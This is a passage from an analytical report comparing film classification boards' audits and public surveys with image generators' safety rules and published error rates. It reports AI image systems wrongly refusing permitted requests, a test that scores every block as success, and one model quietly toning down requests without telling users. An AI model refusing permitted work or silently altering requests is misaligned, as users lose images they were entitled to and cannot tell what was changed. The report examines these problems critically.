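The tool gave 49 titles the same rating as the Board, 13 a higher rating and four a lower one. The ratings never differed by more than one step. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.58.

How well the tool did depends on what counts as success:

| Definition of success | Titles (of 66) | Share |
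|---|---|---|
| **The Board changed neither the rating nor the advice** | 13 | 20% |
| **Same rating** | 49 | 74% |
| **"Broadly consistent"** | 59 | 89% |
| **Same rating or one step higher** | 62 | 94% |

The official test was whether the tool's output was "broadly consistent" with the Board's decisions, a term the government department and Netflix had defined together. The tool's rating had to be the same as the Board's, or one step higher if the case could be considered borderline. Its content advice also had to use wording from an agreed list and describe something that was in the film. Three of the 62 titles failed because of their content advice. The tool's advice listed mild violence for *Chasing Perfection* and *Gour Hari Dastaan*, which had none, and drug references for the children's series *Free Rein*, which also had none.

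The department accepted higher ratings because it thought only lower ones failed to protect viewers. It also noted that Board members sometimes disagreed about a film. In the pilot, it had described a borderline case as one where the arguments for the higher and lower ratings are equally valid.

In the 2018 audit, the borderline condition didn't exclude anything. The tool rated thirteen titles higher than the Board did, and only *Chasing Perfection* failed, because the tool reported violence that wasn't there. The second part of *Follow This* passed, although the tool gave it an MA 15+ for strong drug use and strong coarse language. The Board gave it an M for mature themes and mentioned neither drugs nor language, which doesn't sound like an evenly balanced case. If auditors always accept a higher rating as borderline, a tool that rated every G, PG and M title one step too high could score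 close to 100%.

Forgiving overly strict ratings more readily than overly lenient ones is reasonable for films, since an adult can watch a film whatever its rating. It would be much less reasonable for an image generator, where being too strict often means refusing the request. A developer needs to count wrongful refusals separately instead of forgiving them.

### How much 66 titles can show

A random sample of 66 titles leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the tool matched the Board on 49 of them, its true rate of agreement for the year was probably between 63% and 83% (95% interval). For "broadly consistent" decisions, the range is about 80% to 95%. The pilot's figure was 93%, so the apparent decline to 89% could easily be chance. The department suggested that the smaller sample might explain the decline. Smaller samples do give more variable results, but not systematically lower ones.

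The four low ratings are the most worrying result and also the least certain. At a rate of four in 66, about 120 of the year's 2,027 titles would have too low a rating, but the plausible range is roughly 50 to 300. The tool rated three of the four titles M, while the Board rated them MA 15+. This difference matters because M is only a recommendation, whereas MA 15+ carries legal restrictions.

The Board rated only nine of the 66 titles MA 15+, and the tool missed three of them. With so few titles, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about an eighth to two-thirds. The overall agreement rate of 74% doesn't show how often the tool misses MA 15+ titles, so a developer testing an AI judge should include many images near the limit.

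Complaints would not have revealed the problem. Between the tool's final approval in October 2018 and the following June, officials received two complaints about its decisions, one about the baking show *Nailed It*.

The audit also didn't test whether the tool could refuse classification, although that ability was a condition of approval. The tool refused nothing in 2018, presumably because there was nothing to refuse. Netflix said it doesn't stream material that the Board would be likely to refuse. The developer of an image generator can't assume that such material will be absent.

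A more basic gap in the audit is that nobody knows how often two groups of Board members would have made the same decisions. If a second group had rated the same 66 titles without seeing the first group's decisions, a 75% match would mean the tool was about as good as a Board member, while a 95% match would mean it was much worse.

### Why the Board revoked 80% of the decisions

The Board revoked 53 of the 66 decisions, or 80%, but in 36 of those cases it agreed with the rating and changed only the content advice. Some changes gave viewers significantly different information. For the second season of the crime series *Marcella*, the tool warned of strong violence and strong blood and gore, while the Board's advice was "Strong themes". For *Been So Long*, the Board added drug use and sexual references.

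Both titles still counted as broadly consistent because the test penalised the tool for warning about something absent but not for leaving out something present. The same happened with *Cam*, a film Netflix had asked the Board to check. The tool's advice was strong violence and strong themes, which the Board replaced with "Strong themes, sex and nudity". The tool's advice would have misled a parent who minded sex more than violence.

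Other changes are hard to explain. The tool rated both *Papa the Great* and *Dukhtar* M, with the advice "Violence Mature Themes". The Board's own advice for both was "Mature themes and violence". Yet the Board let the tool's decision on *Papa the Great* stand and revoked the one on *Dukhtar* for "different consumer advice". Unless the published list contains a mistake, the Board treated two identical cases differently.

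So the 80% partly measures how freely the Board words its own advice. The department called the Board's wording "fluid in nature", while Netflix had programmed its tool to pick from a list the Board had supplied. No tool could reproduce advice that the Board might have worded differently on another day. The department recommended no change to the tool's approval but saw a need to review how the Board and the tools used content advice.

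Developers may see something similar if they score an AI judge on whether both its decision and its reason match a human's. Free-text reasons will differ even between judges who agree on everything that matters. A fixed list of reasons makes the comparison fairer, as long as the human has to use it too.

### The checks of 2024–25

The annual reports of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board show how often the Board and its delegates revoked the decisions they checked in 2024–25:

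| Who made the decision | Decisions | Checked thoroughly | Revoked | Rating changed | Only advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Netflix tool** | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 10 | 22 |
| **Spherex tool** | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 4 | 7 |
| **Amazon tool** | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 5 | 2 |
| **Accredited classifiers** | 2,958 | 79 | 49 (62%) | 27 | 22 |
| **IARC software** | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 2,192 | 1,649 |

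None of the percentages is an error rate. The Board gives the film tools' decisions a general check and looks thoroughly only at those it has a reason to doubt, such as a complaint, media commentary or content advice that might concern the public. For games, the checkers target first-person shooters, gore and simulated gambling to find more decisions that need changing, and they do change more of these than of decisions selected at random.

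The Board revoked 32 of 2,237 Netflix decisions, so at least 1.4% were wrong in its view. If the 46 titles it examined were typical, the error rate would be about 70%. The true rate could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

The revocation rates also exaggerate the differences between the three film tools. Netflix's rate was more than twice Amazon's, but the Board changed the rating itself in 22% of its thorough checks for Netflix, 21% for Spherex and 23% for Amazon. Nearly all of the gap in revocation rates came from content advice. The samples are small, so the close match between the three is partly luck, but the figures don't show that Amazon's tool assigns ratings more accurately than Netflix's.

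The Board changed 26% of the ratings in the 2018 audit's random sample, but only 22% of the Netflix ratings it chose to check in 2024–25. This is a little odd, since it presumably chose many of those titles because something looked wrong. The tool may have improved, the Board may have become more tolerant, or the Board's suspicions may be a poor guide to which ratings are wrong. Forty-six titles are too few to decide between these explanations.

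The Board changed the rating in 34% of its thorough checks of accredited classifiers. This doesn't show that trained people do worse than software, because the Board may have chosen the two groups of titles differently, and people may get the harder films. The results also give no sign that the people did better.

The corrections went in different directions. When the Board changed a Netflix rating, it lowered it in eight cases out of ten, but it raised four of the five Amazon ratings it changed. Checkers raised 1,892 of the IARC ratings and lowered 300. That fits the worry that game developers understate what is in their games, but checkers who look for violent games with low ratings will mostly find ratings to raise anyway.

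Before revoking an accredited classifier's decision, the Board must explain its grounds in writing and allow seven days for a reply. It doesn't need to do this for decisions made by software. The procedure takes time, but it gives the classifier a chance to point out something the Board has missed.

Newer counts should be in the 2025–26 report, which Australian Classification lists in *Annual reports*. In its one-page plan for 2026–27, the Classification Board lists "Inconsistent industry self-classification" among the issues around its work and promises to monitor the accuracy of all four tools and the accredited classifiers.

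### Audited self-rating in Britain

The BBFC has a similar arrangement with streaming companies, though it has published much less about the results. Netflix has rated its own catalogue under BBFC standards since their partnership began, and the BBFC audits some of it each month. Prime Video moved to self-rating in July 2025 after a 12-month pilot. The BBFC also audits Prime Video's decisions and regularly trains Prime Video staff.

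When the BBFC announced its 2025 annual report, it said that these audits and training ensured "the highest levels of accuracy", but it didn't say how often its auditors disagreed with either company. It instead gave survey results in which 96% of parents found the ratings on Netflix helpful and 77% had more confidence in them because they were based on BBFC standards. Parents can't tell from a rating whether the BBFC would have chosen the same one, so their confidence doesn't show how often the companies' ratings match the BBFC's.

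Australia's audit is a better model because it includes all 66 pairs of ratings. It concludes that the tool was a success, but readers who disagree with its definition of success can apply another.

### An AI tool that flags scenes for people to judge

For HBO Max, the BBFC used AI earlier in the process. Before the service launched in Britain in March 2026, a program made for the BBFC scanned the catalogue and marked where violence, nudity, bad language and other issues occurred. Compliance officers reviewed the flagged material and decided all ratings and content advice themselves.

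The BBFC finished the catalogue in six months and estimated that the job would otherwise have taken about 1,570 working days of officers' time. Calculating the saving would require knowing how many days officers actually spent, because about a dozen officers working full time could also do 1,570 days of work in six months.

There is even less evidence on accuracy. The BBFC announced an early prototype of a tagging tool before its 2024 guidelines came out, reporting "80% accuracy when identifying content issues" and a possible time saving of 60%. It didn't explain what the 80% measured. The tool might have found 80% of the issues that officers found, or 80% of its flags might have been correct. The difference matters because missed issues can lead to a wrong rating, while false flags waste an officer's time.

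If the tool finds 80% of issues, the effect on ratings depends on which issues it misses. Missing a mild insult in a violent thriller would not change the rating. But if the tool missed strong scenes as often as mild ones, it would fail to flag the scene that decides the rating in one film out of five. Strong scenes are probably easier to detect, and officers may catch some omissions, particularly if they watch more than the flagged parts. The version used for HBO Max may also be much better than the prototype.

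The BBFC has since won a government grant of £988,856 for a scanning tool called Mira, with a deadline of September 2026 to make it ready for customers. The BBFC says Mira records the strength, severity and timing of each issue without reference to any country's rules. Each country could then apply its own limits, as with the IARC questionnaire. But "strength" and "severity" are much harder to record neutrally than whether a scene contains a gun. If Mira learned what counts as severe from British officers, its records would carry British standards into other countries' ratings.

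The BBFC also expects Mira to reduce human error and bias by flagging details that people miss. The board could test this by having officers watch a random selection of titles in full, without Mira's flags, and then counting the details that only the officers found and those that only Mira flagged.

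## What surveys show about public agreement on harm

An audit can show whether Netflix's software matches the Australian Classification Board's ratings, but not whether parents agree with either. Boards claim to apply public standards, so they regularly survey people about ratings and adjust their criteria in response. Nearly all respondents support having age ratings, but they agree less about borderline scenes, where a drafter most needs help.

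### The BBFC's 2023 consultation

The BBFC revises its guidelines every four to five years after consulting the public. For the 2023 consultation it hired We Are Family, a research agency specialising in families. About 12,000 people took part through an online survey, focus groups, cinema screenings and "film parties" for teenagers. The researchers set up a separate online community where people could discuss scenes of sexual violence more openly.

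Austin (2024), the BBFC's chief executive, wrote in *Changing with the times* that the researchers tested 33 films, 31 trailers, 152 clips and a television episode. (The BBFC's announcement gives slightly lower numbers of trailers and clips.) They were particularly interested in whether people would choose the higher or lower rating for material on the border between two.

Borderline material is the right choice for setting a limit. Almost everyone would give a gentle comedy a PG, so showing people one would teach the BBFC nothing about where PG should end. But people could only comment on the borderline cases they were shown, and the BBFC (2023) recorded in the minutes of its March meeting that its own team was choosing the test material with the agency.

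The new guidelines took effect in May 2024, with these changes:

| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| **Violence, all categories** | Stricter on borderline scenes that are intense, bloody, sadistic or distressing |
| **Sex, between 12A and 15** | Stricter on scenes that are long or rough, or that contain nudity or sexual detail |
| **Language at PG** | Stricter on some sexual and misogynistic terms |
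| **Cannabis at 12A** | More lenient if brief and not glamorised |
| **Solvent misuse** | More lenient, after expert advice |
| **Sex references, between 15 and 18** | More lenient, especially in comedy |
| **Other drugs** | No change |
| **Suicide and self-harm** | No change; content advice still mentions them |

Suicide and self-harm had become the public's second-greatest concern, after sexual violence, yet the BBFC didn't tighten its limits on them. People mostly supported the existing ratings and wanted a warning about the content. So a developer who learns that users worry about a subject should ask what they want done about it before writing a rule to refuse it.

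Opinion also moved in both directions at once, so a drafter can't assume the public becomes more relaxed over time. New Zealanders' tolerance of offensive language in broadcasting fell between 2021 and late 2025, partly reversing a long trend toward greater tolerance, according to the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted*.

### Approving of ratings and agreeing with one

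After the 2023 consultation, the BBFC announced that 90% of parents trusted its ratings all or most of the time and that 87% agreed with them that often. Both figures are about ratings in general, and a parent can trust the BBFC without having thought about where the line between a 12A and a 15 should be.

The BBFC's *Classification Guidelines public consultation 2019* (2019) has figures for individual films. In 2018 researchers completed 10,091 interviews. They asked film viewers about any they had seen from a list of 62 films, some of them controversial on release or borderline in the eyes of the BBFC's own staff. The level of support depended heavily on the question and on who answered it:

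| Who answered | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **General public** | Age ratings are needed | 97% |
| **Adult film viewers** | Mainly or totally agree with the ratings of films they had seen | 92% |
| **Adult film viewers** | Totally agree with all of those ratings | 64% |
| **Teenagers** | Mainly agree with the 15 ratings of films they had seen | 68% |
| **Visitors to the BBFC's website** | Totally agree with all the ratings of films they had seen | 25% |

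Adults rarely disagreed with the ratings of individual films. For 49 of the 62 films, at least 99% of viewers agreed with the rating. The most disputed rating was the 15 given to *Sausage Party*, a crude animated comedy. About 22 of its 310 viewers (7%) disagreed, and all but two of them thought the rating was too low.

These figures probably overstate agreement. The interviewers asked people whether they agreed with a rating the BBFC had already given, and many people will accept an official rating they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The 92% also leaves out the viewers who felt unable to comment, who were about one in five. People also tend to avoid films they expect to find offensive, so some of the people most likely to object never saw them.

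The website's visitors, mostly young male film enthusiasts, were much more critical. Of those who had seen the spy thriller *Red Sparrow*, 20% wanted a higher rating than the 15 it received. For *Suicide Squad*, also rated 15, 18% wanted a lower one. Moving the upper or lower limit of the 15 category would satisfy at most one of these groups.

Among people who disagreed with 15 ratings, most teenagers thought the ratings too high and most adults thought them too low. The BBFC suggested that many of the teenagers were under 15 and were thinking of what they could watch themselves. When objections to a film split evenly, the BBFC concluded that its rating matched public opinion overall. This is a sensible way to place a film on a scale, but an even split shows only that the rating falls in the middle of a disagreement.

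The focus groups saw harder cases and were less satisfied. Participants thought a 15 rating was low for *Wind River*, a thriller with a gang rape, and that an 18 might be better. They also disliked the vague wording of the guidelines. One mother asked, "You've got moderate, what is moderate? Strong, what is strong?" and added that everyone has a different threshold.

For the groups, a fantasy, comic or historical setting usually made violence easier to accept but did little to make sexual violence more acceptable. Scenes that viewers thought could happen to them, such as a car crash or a kidnapping, also stayed disturbing. *Audience Perspectives desk based review* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, reports that both adults and young people there worried far more about realistic violence than fantastical violence. A safety specification could therefore relax its limit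 on violence in fantasy settings while stating that its limit on sexual violence stays the same.

### Sexualised anime

Anime raises some of the same problems as generated images, because its characters are invented and often have no clear age. The BBFC (2025) commissioned We Are Family to study how the British public responds to sexual content in anime. The agency held ten online focus groups with 68 people, then surveyed 2,001 people aged 16 and over. It asked both sets of participants to rate clips, which is a better test than asking whether they agree with an existing rating.

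Survey respondents rated nine of the ten clips in line with the BBFC. This doesn't mean that 90% of people agreed with it. If 40% of respondents rated a clip 15, 30% rated it 12 and 30% rated it 18, the most popular answer would match a BBFC rating of 15 even though 60% had chosen something else. The BBFC's announcement doesn't give the split for each clip.

Respondents agreed more about what makes a borderline scene worse than about what excuses it. Most (86%) thought that abuse by someone in authority, such as a teacher, should count towards a higher rating. Slightly fewer said the same of characters who look or behave like children (82%) and of "fan service", meaning gratuitous nudity or shots intended to titillate (nearly 80%). But only 47% thought that comic or fantastical elements lessened the impact, and 40% thought that brief and infrequent sexual content might deserve a lower rating.

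A developer could therefore expect broad support for a rule that treats a childlike appearance as an aggravating factor, but not for a general exception for cartoons. The 82% who agreed with the principle may still disagree about whether a particular character looks like a child.

The BBFC later described its approach to anime as "strongly supported by the public", citing the 88% of respondents who saw a child protection risk if anime isn't rated appropriately and consistently. But someone who thought the BBFC much too lenient could also see that risk. The BBFC pays for this research and summarises it for the public, so readers should check what respondents were asked before accepting a claim of support.

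### Australian surveys

Australian research shows a similar gap between general approval and views on particular cases. Australian Classification's 2017 study for the government, *Community standards and media content research with the general public*, concluded that the guidelines were largely in line with community standards. In a more recent study, Orima Research showed content to parents, young people, gamers, First Nations people and others, concentrating on the G, PG and M categories. Participants agreed with most of the existing classifications, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Latest research on classification community standards*. They were more tolerant of some swearing than the ratings reflected, and less tolerant of discriminatory language. The department's summary doesn't include figures for how many people held each view.

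The newest survey, from September 2025, was part of the guidelines review commissioned by the Department of Infrastructure. It covered 1,020 people, 218 of them aged 8 to 17, from a panel designed to represent the country. Most adults called warnings about sexual violence, self-harm and suicide "extremely important", and almost nine in ten wanted an independent panel to decide ratings. But the questions were about media habits, the rating symbols and possible reforms, so the answers help a government decide what to put on a label but can't settle whether a particular wound is "moderate" or "strong".

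The reviewers also proposed a permanent advisory council of community members. The Classification Board (2026) opposed this because it foresaw problems with the council's representation, governance and powers, and preferred to consult the public at regular intervals. A council could react faster, but a dozen volunteers might not represent the country any better than the Board does. In *Researching community standards*, the Australian Law Reform Commission had proposed a full review of public attitudes at least every five years. The Commission accepted that "impact" may be a subjective test but doubted that classification could do without it.

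### Asking varied groups about generated images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) directly measured disagreement about generated images. They recruited people from an online platform in roughly equal groups by gender, age and ethnicity. After they removed careless raters, they had 637 people in 30 groups, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. They called the dataset DIVE.

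Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, shown with their prompts, on a five-point scale from "Not at all harmful" to "Completely harmful". They answered once for themselves and once for how others would feel. Of the images, 450 involved bias or stereotypes, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. People from 20 to 30 groups rated each image.

Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.24, compared with 0.91 for coders counting gun violence in films. But the researchers had deliberately picked images on which earlier raters were split, so agreement on ordinary images should be higher. They also asked raters for their opinions without giving them a rule to apply, so the low score doesn't mean that raters would apply a well-written rule inconsistently.

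The differences between demographic groups were real but mostly small. If researchers pick one person from each of two groups at random, a probability of 0.5 means that neither is likelier to give the higher score:

| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman scores higher than man** | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| **Black rater scores higher than White rater** | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| **Aged 18–27 scores higher than 44 and over** | 0.503 | 0.502 |

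Narrower groups differed more. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, the highest ratio in the study. They still disagreed with one another a great deal. If their agreement with everyone else was 0.24, their agreement among themselves was only about 0.33. A developer who asks one member what the group thinks will often get an answer that other members reject.

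Small differences can still change decisions when a few people decide for everyone. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels of five from outside it. Of the 450 bias images, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that outsiders would pass. Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 images of each type that men would pass. Age made little difference for violent or explicit images.

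Professional raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same images, calling 24% unsafe by majority vote. Two automated safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, flagged 34% and 25%. Only 88 images were called unsafe by all three. All three missed many bias-related images that the diverse raters had flagged.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. They used the higher of each person's two scores, so an image could count as harmful because raters thought other people would mind it. They also had no demographic information about the professional raters, who may have differed from the others because of their training, their backgrounds or both.

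Using an AI model to simulate the missing groups' answers didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told a small model to answer as a member of a particular group, its scores correlated only weakly with that group's real answers (0.23), compared with close to zero without the instruction. Larger models may do better, but a developer would need real answers from each group to find out.

### Writing a rule when groups disagree

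Suppose a developer surveys people about a type of stereotyped image. One ethnic group makes up a tenth of users, and 60% of its members find the image seriously harmful, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 24% of users find it seriously harmful, and the developer cannot settle whether to allow it by running more surveys.

Following the majority means allowing an image if most people accept it. This policy is the easiest to check, but small groups will lose whenever they disagree with the majority. Australian judges refused to treat a majority view as decisive, even when a company offered survey evidence of one.

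Protecting the most affected group means refusing the image. The BBFC leaned towards this approach in its research on racism and discrimination, for which it deliberately over-represented minority groups among its 70 participants. A developer who takes this approach has to decide who counts as affected, and 40% of the group in this example don't object to the image. Refusing whatever any group dislikes would also produce many refusals, because even a few objections from each of 30 groups add up, just as errors add up when a generator runs several checks.

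The Australian reviewers suggested accounts in which people could record their preferences and see how well a film matched them, though the Classification Board didn't consider this a priority. An image generator could offer similar settings, and an adult who wants gory pictures could turn them on without exposing anyone else. But a setting protects only the person who controls it, so it wouldn't help the people mocked by a racist caricature that a user makes and posts.

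The developer can also state a value openly, such as "We refuse images that demean people because of their ethnicity, even if most users would accept them." Critics can then argue with the value, and raters only have to decide whether an image demeans someone. The Classification Board came close to doing so when it warned that relying only on evidence of harm might reduce protection from very violent material. It evidently thinks some limits are justified even without proof of harm, and naming them would help raters and distributors.

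Settings with a cautious default seem fairest for gore and nudity that mainly affect the person who asked for them. For images that target other people, a developer should decide whom to protect and state that decision in the rule. Otherwise each rater will decide privately, and their disagreements about values will look like carelessness.

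## What image generators' published rules say

Companies that run image generators publish some of their decisions about whom to protect and how much context should count. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Midjourney all forbid sexual images of children, whatever the context. Their public rules differ much more on violence and adult nudity. Some companies list visible features, while others rely on a few words they don't define.

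### Violence and nudity under four sets of rules

The table summarises wording that the four companies had published by 2025. All of them revise their rules, so the current wording may differ.

| Company | Violence | Adult nudity and sex | Context that can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Generally allowed in art and fiction; no photorealistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts" | No erotic or sexually exploitative images | Creative, educational or documentary purpose |
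| **Google (Gemini app)** | No sensational or gratuitous violence, such as excessive blood, without suitable context | No pornography or explicit sexual acts | Educational, documentary, artistic or scientific purpose |
| **Adobe** | No graphic violence or gore | No pornography or explicit nudity | None listed |
| **Midjourney** | No gore, including blood, severed limbs and mutilated bodies | No nudity or sexual organs | None listed |

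OpenAI's wording comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report on the image generator it added to ChatGPT that March.

If a user asked for a realistic picture of a First World War soldier whose lower leg has been blown off, Midjourney's list would rule it out because the picture contains blood and a severed limb. Under Adobe's rule, the answer depends on what "graphic" means. Google's reviewers would have to decide whether the blood is excessive and whether the historical setting excuses it. OpenAI's rule is the hardest to apply because it forbids photorealistic gore in "certain contexts", and it's unclear whether a historical battle is one of them.

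Midjourney's rule is the easiest to apply consistently, but it also blocks more harmless images than the others do. Read literally, it blocks pictures of a nosebleed or Michelangelo's *David*. Google and OpenAI would probably allow the statue because it isn't erotic, while Adobe's decision would depend on whether it considers marble nudity "explicit".

OpenAI's rule does include one good context factor, photorealism, which a checker can see in the picture. Its rule on hateful symbols is also clearer than its rule on violence. OpenAI allows these symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context, as long as the image doesn't clearly praise an extremist agenda. New Zealand's censors also have to distinguish depicting something from promoting it, but the word "clearly" in OpenAI's rule means that a checker should allow an image if it's doubtful whether it praises such an agenda.

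### OpenAI's Model Spec and the boards' practices

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It had three tiers of disallowed content:

- Only sexual content involving minors was prohibited outright, even if a user supplied the material and asked the model to transform it.
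- Restricted content included hazardous information and sensitive personal data.
- Sensitive content included erotica and gore, which a model could produce in appropriate contexts.

This resembles New Zealand's law, which separates a short list of absolute prohibitions from everything that censors must weigh. But the tiers sort content by type rather than severity. With no equivalent of "mild" or "moderate" gore, a checker has to decide in one step whether an image is acceptable. OpenAI adds extra protections for users it believes are under 18, which gives it two rough age categories. Meta and xAI have gone further and borrowed film ratings.

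The Model Spec contains many worked examples, as the BBFC's guidelines do. When OpenAI revised it in October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and didn't teach anyone how to handle difficult cases. If he is right, OpenAI has made a mistake that the BBFC avoids by showing the public films on the border between two ratings.

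OpenAI does well on dated revisions. It publishes each version of the Model Spec under its date, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the October version around five values and describes new and retired sections. Mowshowitz still worked from a separate comparison of the old and new texts, which turned up many smaller wording changes. A developer could publish such a comparison itself.

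Image generators' published rules are weakest on reasons and appeals. In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, OpenAI describes how its checks block requests. But the cards for March 2025, April 2026 and September 2026 don't describe what reason a user receives for a refusal or any way to appeal it. In Britain, by contrast, a distributor can ask the BBFC to reconsider a decision.

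### How often OpenAI refuses harmless requests

In March 2025 OpenAI measured how often its image generator produced images that broke its policies and how often it refused requests that complied with them. OpenAI hired outside testers to try to get forbidden images, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. These are OpenAI's most useful results for someone drafting rules, because they cover both kinds of error.

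OpenAI ran the test with its prompt and image filters alone, and again with the chat model also able to refuse. It ran a separate test on prompts meant to reflect real use:

| Test prompts | Unsafe images, filters only | Unsafe images, with chat model | Wrongful refusals, filters only | Wrongful refusals, with chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All topics, outside testers** | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
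| **Violence, abuse and hate, outside testers** | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| **Erotic content, outside testers** | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| **Real-world scenarios** | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

For violence, abuse and hate, letting the chat model refuse requests reduced unsafe images by about four percentage points but increased wrongful refusals by about 12. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to produce a gory image than to wrongly refuse an image for a history lesson. OpenAI didn't publish that judgment, but readers can use its figures to make their own.

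The 20.5% for violence comes from testers who were trying to find ChatGPT's limits, so even their permitted requests were probably closer to those limits than ordinary requests are. In the real-world scenarios, wrongful refusals were below 1%. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with its systems. If those systems still wrongly refused 0.7% of permitted requests, that would be about 28 million refusals a week.

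The addendum also reports error rates for a classifier that estimates whether a person in an uploaded photograph is a child. OpenAI tuned it to label ambiguous cases as children. It recognised 97% of the photorealistic children in the test but only 78% of the adults, and a fifth of the images it labelled as children were something else. A cautious default about apparent age produces false positives like these, and few classification boards have measured how often their own defaults do so.

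OpenAI stopped including wrongful refusals in its later cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, it divided the results of prompts designed to produce forbidden images into three groups. These are the figures for the larger of two new models, with the previous model's rate of unsafe images for comparison:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown by Images 2.0 |
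|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexual** | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| **Violence and gore** | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| **All topics** | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

OpenAI counts every block in this test as a success, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. Readers therefore can't tell from the card how many harmless requests the new model refuses. The Australian government's audit of Netflix similarly did not penalize ratings that were too strict.

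The apparent improvement is also uncertain. The percentages for violence are consistent with three unsafe images out of 467 for the new model and nine for the old one. OpenAI noted that none of the differences in unsafe images was statistically significant.

OpenAI's system blocked most of the sexual prompts but answered most of the violent ones with images that the automated grader rated safe. OpenAI may allow more violence than sex, as critics say American film raters do. Or its model may be better at toning down violence, or the violent prompts may have been milder. Showing the images to independent raters would help distinguish between these explanations.

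### When two checks read the same rules

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) makes it possible to compare a prompt check with an image check. OpenAI generated images from 3,112 prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged each image ten times and, by consensus, found that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then recorded which of these each check would have caught:

| | Image check caught it | Image check missed it | Total |
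|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt check caught it** | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| **Prompt check missed it** | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| **Total** | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The two checks gave the same answer for 496 images, or 72%. They would have agreed on about 70% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.07. Kappa is low partly because the sample contains no harmless images for the checks to agree on. Still, whether the prompt check missed a forbidden image is a poor predictor of whether the image check missed it too.

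The two checks tend to miss different images, which is good for safety. Together they caught 96%, whereas two checks that missed the same images would be little better than one. If their false alarms overlap as little, the two together will also wrongly refuse more images than either would alone, but the card has no figures on wrongful refusals.

The results also depend heavily on whether misses are counted as a share of forbidden images or of all images. In a slower "thinking" mode, the model produced far fewer forbidden images, but the checks missed 12.5% of them, compared with 3.9% in the standard mode. In both modes, the forbidden images that got through made up about 0.8% or 0.9% of all images generated. A developer could truthfully say either that the two modes are equally safe or that the checks miss forbidden images about three times as often in thinking mode.

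Results from different cards are also hard to compare. Images 2.0 let through 0.87% in the April test but 1.64% when OpenAI used it as the baseline in September. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards, so the difference isn't evidence of drift.

### Whether similar requests get similar answers

None of these error rates measures whether an image generator treats similar requests the same way. A system could wrongly refuse 5% of requests because it always refuses pictures of surgery, or because it refuses one request in 20 at random. A drafter can fix the consistent fault by rewriting the rule, but rewording may not help with random refusals.

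OpenAI has data that could separate these faults. It ran the April prompts through thinking mode more than twice on average, producing 6,944 images. But it combined the results and didn't report how often the same prompt had different outcomes, or how often the grader's ten judgments of an image disagreed. Those two figures would be the closest equivalent to two panels rating the same film.

*A Safety Report* describes outside researchers' tests of Google's Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. On a benchmark of prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, Google's model had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream had 40%. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's 99%, because the prompts and the definition of "safe" were different.

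The researchers found that Google's model often quietly changed a request to produce a milder picture. Seedream either blocked the request or, if its filter failed, tended to produce a highly toxic image. Inconsistency therefore matters more with Seedream. If two users made similar requests, one could get a refusal and the other a very gruesome image, while with Google's model they might get two pictures that differ only in the amount of blood.

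When an image generator tones down a request, the user may never learn that a safety rule changed the picture. The BBFC tells a distributor which cuts it wants, and an image generator could similarly add a short note, such as "I left out the open wound."

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, is the nearest thing to an outside appeals panel for AI images. It publishes detailed reasons for its rulings. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but can reject its wider recommendations. The Board decides whether an image may stay online, not whether a generator may produce it, so its rulings concern images that a generator's own checks failed to stop or that came from a generator with no checks.

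In July 2024 the Board ruled on two explicit AI images of women who resembled public figures. One, on Instagram, showed a nude woman who looked like an Indian public figure. A user reported it, but Meta's system closed the report automatically because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours. The same thing happened to the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case.

The other image, posted to a Facebook group for AI art, showed a man groping a nude woman who looked like an American public figure. Meta removed the image automatically because it was already in a bank of known violations. Meta told the Board that it had relied on media reports to decide which images to add to the bank, and that there had been no reports about the Indian woman's image.

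The Board decided that both images broke the same rule and that Meta should have removed both. Meta had treated them differently because of press coverage rather than what they showed, so rewording its rule wouldn't have prevented the difference.

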